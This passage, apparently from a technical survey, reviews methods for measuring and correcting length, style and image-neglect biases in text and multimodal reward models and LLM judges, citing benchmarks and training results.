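Agreement with people improved much less than the overall rate suggests. After training, the models disagreed with the human majority 3.6 percentage points less often. If every changed verdict moved from the longer version to the shorter one, about 15 verdicts changed per 100 pairs, of which 9 began to match the human choice and 6 stopped matching it. When the team trained on length alone, the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement ran from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. The models chose padded versions less often after training,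 but there is no good evidence that they learned which padding people dislike.

The unpadded answer is the preferred one in every synthetic length pair, so a model trained on enough of them could end up choosing padded answers less often than people do. Something similar may have happened with flattery. The reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and after training against flattery their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though that change is within the margin of error.

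### Pairs that hold content or length fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, avoid one-sided pairs by matching lengths. They started with 50,000 text pairs in which the preferred answer, A, was longer than the other, B, and used GPT-4o-mini to edit the answers in two ways. One edit changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by removing filler from A until it is about as long as B. The other keeps the length but makes the content worse by removing or replacing information.

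The first edit also tests for length bias. If a reward model scores A above B, but scores B above the shortened A, length probably decided the original ranking. Kim and colleagues call this a preference flip and classify a pair as biased if more than half of its edited versions cause one. By this rule, 47% of the pairs were biased.

They then trained on about 412,000 pairs of two kinds. In the first, B beats the version of A that has B's length. In the second, A beats its own damaged version. The two answers in each pair are about equally long, so the model can't lower its loss by favoring long or short answers.

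On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the accuracy of a reward model with 3 billion parameters rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would give about 50% on both tests, so the training removed the model's preference for long answers without teaching it another way to pick the better one. The new labels may be part of the problem, because Kim and colleagues had discarded the original labels and used another small model's scores to decide that B was better.

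The corrected model was nevertheless more useful in reinforcement learning. The answering model trained with it wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the uncorrected model, and its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 32.6%, compared with 28.5%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%. Removing a constant pressure to write more may help even when the reward model is poor at ranking benchmark answers.

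A second way to change the data leaves the answers alone and varies the question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compare two prompts for one answer:

$$P(x_c \succ x_r \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_c,y) - r(x_r,y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $x_c$ the prompt it fits better and $x_r$ the prompt it fits worse. To make these prompt pairs, the researchers add a length instruction to the original prompt. For example, adding "Use at most 20 words" makes an 80-word chosen answer fit worse, so the original prompt is $x_c$. For a rejected answer, they add an instruction that the answer satisfies, so the new prompt is $x_c$.

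If the score contains a fixed bonus for length, the bonus cancels out because it is the same on both sides of each new pair. The model can lower its loss on these pairs only by checking the answer's length against the instruction, so it learns to treat length as something a user may ask for. However, the new pairs do not directly penalise the bonus, and the original pairs, which are still used in training, may reward it. Any reduction in bias has to come from the network learning to separate length from quality.

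Cai, Zhu and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed ODIN, an earlier method that scores length and quality with separate heads. Answering models trained with the DPO version of their method won more comparisons while writing shorter answers.

The length instructions would be the easiest of these data remedies to use in image tasks, because they change neither the image nor the answer. A model that rewrites an answer about a photograph may add details that aren't in the photograph, so someone would have to check its edits.

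### Fitting and removing the length curve

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each word or character. This assumes that the length bonus grows at a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. If a model gives a bonus of 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bonus at 100 tokens but leaves a 300-token answer 2 points too low.

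Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the curve instead. After ordinary training of the reward model, a small second network receives only the length of each answer and produces a prediction $\hat{r}$ of the reward $r$. The two networks then take turns to train, switching every eight steps, with these losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\,|\rho(r,\hat{r})|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} = |\rho(r,\hat{r})| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$$

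$\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The small network is trained to maximize the correlation, while the reward model is trained to weaken it and still rank the chosen answers first. If the reward model starts rewarding length in a new way, the small network can learn that too.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on dialogues with human labels, where the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs. These are the accuracies in per cent:

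| Reward model | Correction | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | None | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | Fixed length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

For Gemma, the gap between the two groups shrank from 33 points to 3. The fixed penalty gave the same accuracy on all pairs but left a gap of 28 points. The correction did not go too far for either model on this test. When Gemma's reward model selected from eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate of its selections rose from 62.9% to 66.7%, and their average length fell from 179 tokens to 123.

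This method would be less reliable on a dataset of images, because it computes the correlation across answers to different prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model can score all captions higher than all answers to counting questions, and captions are also longer. The small network would fit some of this difference as length bias, although it doesn't affect which of two captions for the same image scores higher. Fitting the curve to differences between answers to the same prompt would avoid the problem.

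### Correcting scores without retraining

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a finished reward model while it scores answers. They run 500 benchmark examples through the model and record the activation of every neuron at the last token. For length and four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with the feature, positively or negatively. During scoring, they replace the activations $m$ of these neurons with fixed values $m^{*}$, the medians over the 500 examples. The comparison between two answers becomes

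$$r(x_1, m^{*}) - r(x_2, m^{*})$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each consist of the question and one answer. The selected neurons now have the same values for both answers, so they can't favour either.

The method left most of the length bias in place. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, the reward model FsfairX scored 77.9% before the intervention and 78.0% after it. Where the better answer was longer, it scored 95.1% before and 95.3% after. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character did much better on the first group (85.1%) but slightly worse on the second (93.5%). Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids this trade-off, but that is partly because it changes very little. For FsfairX it replaced roughly 1,900 of 2.2 million activations. In a smaller model it replaced about 21,000 of 1.2 million, and accuracy where the better answer was shorter still rose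 by only 0.1 points.

A likely reason is that neurons that correlate with length do not necessarily pass length information on to the reward. Other neurons may also carry the same information, in which case blocking only some of them makes little difference.

The researchers also used FsfairX to label DPO training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With labels from the unmodified reward model, the trained model had a win rate of 49.7%. The intervention raised this to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. After adjustment for length, the penalty did best, at 44.0%, compared with 39.5% for the intervention and 37.8% for no correction. Which method is better therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers one considers legitimate.

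### When a correction overshoots

RM-Bench, a benchmark for text reward models, can show whether a correction has gone too far. It has a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in the Hard ones the incorrect answer does, and in the Normal ones both have the same style. The table gives accuracies in per cent from Shinoda and colleagues for FsfairX, and from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, for Gemma 2 9B:

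| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Local regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

Local regression estimates the reward bonus at each length from the rewards of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. This correction reversed the bias in FsfairX. The model became 20 points more accurate when the correct answer had the plainer style, but its average accuracy stayed the same.

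The reweighting method is gentler. Wang and colleagues estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then retrain with weights chosen to worsen the Easy results and improve the Hard ones. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, but the model still preferred the richer style. Normal accuracy, which measures how well the model recognises correct answers when style gives no help, did not improve. Because the weights were chosen to change RM-Bench results, RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, is a fairer check of general ability. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points.

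Training data can cause an overshoot as well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they used a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the final answer. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. These are the results in per cent, before and after the team's own correction:

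| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | Long correct solution, before | Short correct solution, after | Long correct solution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |

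DeBERTa, the oldest model, has the familiar bias toward long solutions. It can't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, yet it prefers the correct solution 83.7% of the time when the correct one is long. The four newer models are biased toward short solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the incorrect solution in 18.8% of problems when the correct one was short and in 43.8% when it was long, so in at least a quarter of the problems, expanding the correct solution made the model prefer a shorter wrong one.

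Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible and fits the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models were trained on an earlier Skywork collection and still favoured padding. But the two studies used different tests, and the newer models differ from DeBERTa in much more than their data. Training one model on the same collection before and after curation would test the explanation better.

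The experiment also has no long incorrect solution. If the newer models penalise length itself, they should lower the score of a long incorrect solution as much as that of a long correct one. If they lower only the correct solution's score, the extra text may have made its steps harder to follow, or the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. On RewardBench 2, however, these models' rewards still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A model can apparently favour long answers in general but penalise them in mathematics, and a single correction for all prompts would not account for that difference.

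Fein and colleagues' remedy works on the list of numbers, $h$, that the network passes to its reward head. They average $h$ over long correct solutions and over short ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

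If the reward head is a single linear layer with weights $w$, the new score is

$$w^{\top}h_{\text{null}} = w^{\top}h - (p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$$

The last term is the reward the original head gave for verbosity. It is positive in a model that rewards long answers and negative in one that penalizes them, so the same formula corrects both. Suppose $w^{\top}p$ is −0.5, and $p^{\top}h$ is 1 for a short solution and 3 for a long one. The original head subtracted 0.5 points from the short solution and 1.5 from the long one. The correction adds both amounts back, which removes the long solution's 1-point disadvantage.

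The correction closed most of the gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but the small improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa dropped to about 46% with both versions, which shows that nearly all of its apparent skill had come from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models selected from 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the share of correct selections rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

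To select answers to general chat prompts, the researchers built a new direction from chat examples instead of reusing the mathematical one. A multimodal reward model would probably need its own direction, built from short and padded answers about the same images.

### A test for image tasks

The missing long incorrect answer is easy to add in an image task. For the photograph of two mugs, the short answers could be "Two mugs" and "Three mugs". The long ones could be "Looking at the counter and counting the mugs on it, the total comes to two mugs" and the same sentence with "three". The padding adds no information, which keeps length separate from informativeness. A discriminative reward model scores all four answers with the photograph and again without it. It might give these scores:

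| Answer | With the photograph | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Incorrect, short | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Correct, long | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Incorrect, long | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With $r_{CS}$ for the score of the correct short answer, $r_{IL}$ for that of the incorrect long one, and so on, the average effects of correctness and length are

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{CS}-r_{IS}) + (r_{CL}-r_{IL})\big], \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{CL}-r_{CS}) + (r_{IL}-r_{IS})\big]$$

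$C$ is 0.7 with the photograph and 0 without it, while $L$ is 0.5 with the photograph and 0.6 without it. This model uses the photograph to recognise the correct count, but its length bonus comes from the text and changes little when the photograph is added.

The correct short answer beats the incorrect long one by $C - L$, here 0.2 points, and the correct long answer beats the incorrect short one by $C + L$. The correct answer therefore wins both comparisons only if $C$ is larger than $|L|$. If a correction changed $L$ to −0.9 and left $C$ at 0.7, the incorrect short answer, "Three mugs", would beat the correct long one by 0.2 points.

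$C$ should average close to zero without the image. If it doesn't, the wording alone indicates which answers are correct, perhaps because larger numbers are more often wrong in the test. Scoring the same four answers with a second photograph, of three mugs, prevents this because each answer is then correct for one photograph and incorrect for the other.

For a generative judge, we can measure accuracy on each of the four possible pairings of a correct and an incorrect answer instead of using the scores, showing each pair in both orders. With about 400 questions, each accuracy would have a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points.

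A second set of long answers should add true details instead of padding, and people should choose between the long and short versions. Their choices show how much preference for length is legitimate for each kind of question. Running the whole test before and after a length correction would then show whether $L$ has moved towards the human preference or past it. If $C$ shrinks when the photograph is present, the correction has also weakened the model's ability to tell which answer the photograph supports.

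## Pairs made by altering the image or the answer

Controlled comparisons like the one with two and three mugs can be used for training as well as testing. These pairs, usually called counterfactual, start with a correct answer about an image. One then changes a single fact in the answer, or changes the image so that a different answer becomes correct. If everything else stays the same, only a model that uses the image can tell which answer is better.

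### A pair that needs its photograph

Suppose a dataset contains a photograph of two red mugs, the question of how many there are, and the correct answer "There are two red mugs next to the kettle." Changing "two" to "three" gives a rejected answer that is equally long, fluent and confident.

In practice a language model usually writes the altered answer, and it may return "There appear to be three red mugs next to the kettle." The count is wrong, as intended, but the wording has also changed. Suppose "appear to be" occurs in 60% of the altered answers and, independently, in 10% of the originals. Then only the rejected answer contains the phrase in 54% of pairs, and only the chosen answer does in 4%. A reward model that can detect nothing else learns to subtract $\ln(0.54/0.04)$, about 2.6 points, from the score of an answer containing the phrase. The loss is then already low on pairs where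 only the rejected answer contains it, so those pairs teach the model almost nothing about counting mugs.

The one-word edit can leak too, if most edits raise the count. Adding the second photograph from the four-answer test, with three mugs, solves this in training as well. Let $d$ be the lead that a model without access to the images gives the "two" sentence. This lead is the same for both photographs, so the average Bradley-Terry loss over the two pairs is

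$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-d)$$

The lowest possible loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, at $d = 0$, the same as from guessing. Even the phrase "appear to be" no longer helps, because each sentence is preferred once and rejected once.

Editing a photograph can introduce new cues. If an image editor pasted in the third mug every time, a model could look for signs of pasting instead of counting. Adding a mug in half of the edits and removing one in the other half would balance this, as would using two real photographs. The three datasets below keep one image per prompt and vary only the answers, so they lack the protection that changing the image gives against cues in the wording.

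### Answers written without the image or the question

A vision-language model often gives a bad answer when part of its input is missing. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, used this to build the RLAIF-V-Bias dataset. They started with the pairs in RLAIF-V, which open models had labelled, and used LLaVA-v1.5-7B to generate two more answers to each prompt.

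The first time, they masked the image, so the model had to rely on the question and general knowledge. For example, a model that can't see a photograph of a polar bear may say the bear is brown when asked whether it is white. The second time, they masked the question, and the model tended to describe the picture regardless of what the user had asked. They used both answers as additional rejected answers, each paired with the chosen answer from RLAIF-V. *DT2IT-MRM* uses a milder form of the first step, adding noise to the image to obtain weaker answers.

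Zhang and colleagues did not filter the results, so some labels are wrong. For example, if the photograph does show a brown bear, the answer written without seeing it is correct. A caption written without seeing the question is also a good answer if the question was "Describe the image."

The two answers in a pair also differ in more than one respect. In a sample the team annotated by hand, their lengths differed by about 60 tokens on average when the model had not seen the image, and by about 200 when it had not seen the question. The 200-token gap ran in opposite directions for bad answers and accidentally good ones. A long caption in reply to "What is the person wearing?" is also clearly off topic, so a reward model could reject it without the image.

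### A loss that tolerates wrong labels

Ordinary DPO uses binary cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the label. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a mislabelled pair can have a large effect. The mean absolute error, $1-p$, never exceeds 1 and tolerates wrong labels better, but training with it is slower. Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (NaPO) lies between the two:

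$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad p = \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy and $\beta$ a scaling constant. With $q = 1$ the loss is the mean absolute error, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy.

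Differentiating the loss shows what $q$ does. A pair's pull on the lead of its chosen answer is $1-p$ under cross-entropy and $p^{\,q}(1-p)$ under NaPO:

| Probability given to the label | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, $q = 0.5$ | Pull, $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At $q = 0.5$, a pair whose label the model considers very improbable has less influence on training than a pair whose two answers it rates about equally. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that contradict the model's usual predictions. Pairs with such labels are often the ones that can't be judged without the image, and the reweighting method of Li and colleagues was designed to give those pairs more influence.

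Zhang and colleagues adjust $q$ during training:

$$q = 1-\sigma(\alpha\psi)$$

Here $\psi$ is the average lead of the chosen answers in a batch, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. When the average lead is zero, $q = 0.5$, and a larger lead moves the loss closer to cross-entropy. The rule comes from the hand-annotated sample of 100 prompts, in which accidentally good answers trailed the chosen answer by less than bad ones did. Because $q$ is the same for the whole batch, it cannot single out a mislabelled pair, so the factor $p^{\,q}$ has to do that.

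The original RLAIF-V pairs keep the DPO loss, and another set of weights gives more influence to whichever of the three kinds of pair has the largest margin.

The team evaluated the method on VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model follows commonsense and language-based expectations instead of the image, and on Object HalBench, which counts answers that mention absent objects. All figures are percentages:

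| Answering model | Training | Commonsense score (higher is better) | Language score (higher is better) | Answers with invented objects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | DPO on RLAIF-V | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | DPO on RLAIF-V-Bias | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | None | 31.5 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
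| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | DPO on RLAIF-V | 37.1 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Full method | 42.1 | 25.1 | 23.7 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method beats DPO on the original data by 19.5 and 18.6 points on VLind-Bench. The new pairs alone account for only 4.0 and 6.8 of those points, so most of the gain depends on how the training handles them. The gain does not come from the larger amount of data either, since the scores were still 51.3% and 40.9% when each batch used only one of the three kinds of pair to match the size of RLAIF-V.

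The starting scores of exactly zero look odd and suggest a fixed habit, such as agreeing with every statement. Breaking that habit could produce a large gain without much better use of the image. The larger model started from a more normal level and gained only 5.0 and 3.9 points over DPO. It also trained for one pass over the data instead of four, on rejected answers that the smaller model had written.

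The fall in invented objects is more convincing, because the model did not achieve it by leaving out real objects. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the smaller model's answers covered 52.0% of the objects present after DPO and 54.1% after the full method, while the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 23.4% to 20.7%.

All these results concern a model that writes answers. DPO also gives the model an implicit score for judging answers, but Zhang and colleagues did not test how well that score works. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs might learn only to recognise answers that are off topic or have a typical length.

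### One visual error in an otherwise sound answer

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* applies the idea to the judge. Perceptual judgment bias is a judge's failure to mark down an answer that contradicts the image, whether or not the judge can read the image correctly. The remedy is the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset (PPJD), a training set of about 3,000 examples.

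The examples come from MMPR, the large multimodal dataset that also appeared in the *BaseReward* comparison. A preferred answer in MMPR may be wrong, so a strong model such as GPT-5 first compares it with the known solution, and the team discards the example if the two differ. The strong model then lists three to six visual facts that the question depends on but does not state, such as counts, colours and positions. Finally, it writes two altered answers. One changes visual facts but keeps the reasoning, and the other also adds a logical error.

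For the mug photograph, the original might be "There are two mugs and each guest needs one, so two guests can have tea." The first altered version would be "There are three mugs and each guest needs one, so three guests can have tea." The second would also count three mugs but conclude that six guests can have tea. The prompt requires altered versions to keep the original's structure, format and level of detail but reach a different final answer. An automatic check removes versions that still reach the correct answer.

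During training, the judge scores the three answers together, and the scores give a ranking. The target ranking puts the original first and the version with both errors last. The paper derives the reward from an edit distance, but the values it lists follow a simpler rule:

$$R = 1-\frac{k}{3}$$

where $k$ is the number of pairs, out of three, that the judge puts in the wrong order. An output in an invalid format earns nothing.

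A judge can get most of this reward without the image. If it recognises faulty logic, it can always put the version with both errors last and guess the order of the other two, which gives rewards of 1 and 2/3 equally often, or 0.83 on average. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), partly makes up for this. The judge writes five verdicts on each example, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three verdicts receive 1 and two receive 2/3, the scaled rewards are about +0.8 and −1.2, the same as if the original rewards had been 1 and 0. So once the judge reliably spots bad logic, the comparison that requires the image gets the full training signal.

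The main baseline is Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a judge trained only on text-based reasoning. The team altered answers from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark in the same way and counted how often each judge failed to prefer the original to the version with only visual errors. They also asked each judge the underlying question directly, which separates misreadings of the image from failures to use what the judge can see:

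| Judge | Errors where it also fails the question | Errors where it answers the question correctly | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge after training on PPJD | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of the baselines' errors occurred on questions that the judge could answer. After training, Flex-Judge made 39% fewer errors in total.

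On the benchmark's original answers, which people had compared, the improvement was much smaller. In a separate experiment, the team trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 samples of ordinary MMPR pairs or of PPJD. The table shows agreement with people on pairs, excluding ties, and the distance from human rankings of several answers:

| Training data and reward | Agreement on pairs | Distance from human ranking (lower is better) |
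|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| MMPR, reward for each pair | 64.1% | 0.515 |
| PPJD, reward for each pair | 64.4% | 0.513 |
| PPJD, ranking reward | 64.8% | 0.500 |

Most of the gain on pairs came from further training on any preference data. Replacing ordinary pairs with altered ones added only 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking improved more with the full method. Its score on pairs rose from 66.3% to 69.1%, and its ranking distance fell from 0.498 to 0.444, but that experiment did not compare the method with training on ordinary pairs.

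The paper also claims that Flex-Judge matches GPT-4o at scoring single answers, with an average correlation with human scores of 0.466, against 0.439 for GPT-4o. This comparison is doubtful because the trained Flex-Judge's correlations on the 14 parts of the benchmark average only 0.350, while GPT-4o's average 0.439, as reported.

### PreferenceHack

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses altered answers as a test. Its PreferenceHack benchmark has six parts, each with 920 test pairs and 80 examples for adapting a judge. The three image parts use photographs with a correct and an incorrect caption from SugarCrepe, a collection intended to replace image-text tests that models could game. GPT-4o-mini altered only the incorrect caption, making it longer, giving it a structured format or making its tone more positive, while keeping the factual error.

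The other three parts contain only text, and not all of them are built the same way. In the length part, people wrote the chosen summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote deliberately tedious ones as the rejected answers. It was told to repeat itself and add no new facts, so the long summaries are not necessarily wrong. In the positivity part, the rejected answer is a flattering rewrite with the useful information removed.

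The judges are general vision-language models, used either with a prompt or with "activation steering", instead of trained reward models. For steering, the team runs the adaptation examples through the model and averages the activations of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. They then insert the averages from selected heads while the model judges new answers, without changing its weights. These are the accuracies in per cent:

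| Judge | Text: length | Text: format | Text: positivity | Image: length | Image: format | Image: positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 | 22.4 | 55.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted with 8 examples | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 | 25.4 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
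| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, prompted | 14.5 | 44.9 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, steered | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 | 65.7 | 83.5 | 85.3 |

GPT-4o chose the long, false caption in almost 78% of pairs. A judge that ignored both length and image would choose it half the time, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o prefers longer captions. The 3.9% on text summaries is harder to interpret because some of the long summaries may be more complete than the short ones. Positive tone misled GPT-4o and Qwen far less often than length did.

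The high scores after steering do not show that the models now use the photographs. In the image length part, the longer caption is wrong in every pair, so always picking the shorter one would score 100% without the image. The 80 adaptation examples have the same pattern and could teach that rule. Steering may therefore have replaced a preference for long captions with one for short captions. Adding long correct captions and short incorrect ones, as in the test with the four mug answers, would distinguish use of the photographs from a preference for short captions.

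### Traces of editing

The same doubt applies to any dataset in which an AI system edits only the rejected answers. POVID's inserted errors let a reward model without images reach 99.5% on held-out pairs. PPJD's prompt requires the same format and level of detail, which prevents the most obvious traces of editing, but the chosen answers still come from MMPR and the rejected ones from the rewriting model. Having that model paraphrase the chosen answers too would remove this difference.

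Training a text-only classifier on the altered pairs, as Li and colleagues did with POVID, can show how much of the problem remains. With 600 test pairs, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. A clearly higher score means that the wording helps predict the label, either because editing left traces or because some altered facts are implausible, such as a green polar bear. A score near 50% is less conclusive, because a larger classifier might find cues that a small one misses.

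*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* does not appear to report such a test. An easier test would be to give the trained judge the altered answers without their images. The judge would be relying on the wording if its accuracy stayed near 86%, and would need the image if its accuracy fell close to 50%.

The published errors are weak evidence that the judge learned to do more than spot traces of editing. Errors fell by 46% on questions that Flex-Judge could answer and by 29% on those it could not. Spotting traces should help about equally in both cases, while checking the image helps only when the judge can read it. But training may also have changed which questions the judge can answer, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

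The other check is whether the training transfers to unedited pairs, where the errors are natural and contain no traces of editing. Training on PPJD beat training on ordinary pairs by only 0.3 points. This is a poor result, but the benchmark is not well suited to detecting better use of images. Zou and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o the images raised its score by only 1 point. The swapped-image test in *MM-JudgeBias*, or Khanbayov and Kurban's edited images, would show more directly whether a judge trained on PPJD uses the image more than one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

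## DT2IT-MRM: pairs drawn from one model and scored twice

If the two answers in a pair come from different systems, their style can reveal the label even when neither answer has been edited. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues sample both answers from one model. GPT-5.2 then scores every answer twice, once alongside the competing answers and once alone, and the team keeps only the pairs whose answers rank in the same order both times.

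This produced 337,000 pairs about single images. The team made another 133,000 from people's choices between generated images. They used both sets to train the first version of a discriminative reward model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model.

### When the writer gives the label away

For the image questions in *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B. Knowing which model wrote an answer helps predict its label, but not with certainty.

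In part of the data for another reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, an answer's source completely determines its label. For general questions and questions about text-rich images, the chosen answers come from existing fine-tuning datasets, and the rejected answers all come from one model, IXC-2.5 (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*). GPT-4o looks for generated answers that are worse than the existing one, so a generated answer is never the chosen one. The mathematics and instruction-following data have less of this problem because a program labels those answers by checking them against a known solution.

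Mixing in pairs with a single writer does not cure the bias. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the pairs have two different writers, and the stronger writer wins a fraction $w$ of those. A reward model that can detect only the writer adds $b$ points to the stronger one's answers. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(b) = (1-m)\ln 2 + m\big[-w\ln\sigma(b) - (1-w)\ln\sigma(-b)\big]$$

In a single-writer pair, both answers get the bonus or neither does, so it cancels out and the loss stays at $\ln 2$. The best bonus satisfies $\sigma(b) = w$ for any $m$ above zero; if $m$ is zero, the bonus cannot lower the loss. If the stronger writer wins 70% of the mixed pairs, the best bonus is 0.85 points whether mixed pairs make up all of the data or 5% of it. A smaller share only makes training approach that value more slowly. If the stronger writer always wins, as in the IXC-2.5-Reward subsets, the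 loss keeps falling as the bonus grows.

The clearest evidence that this matters in practice comes from text-only models. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six answering models with DPO on safety pairs, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model in training wrote every rejected one. A linear classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way gave a fully harmful answer to 56% of 100 test prompts designed to elicit one. When the model wrote both answers and a reward model picked the better one, the figure was 16%.

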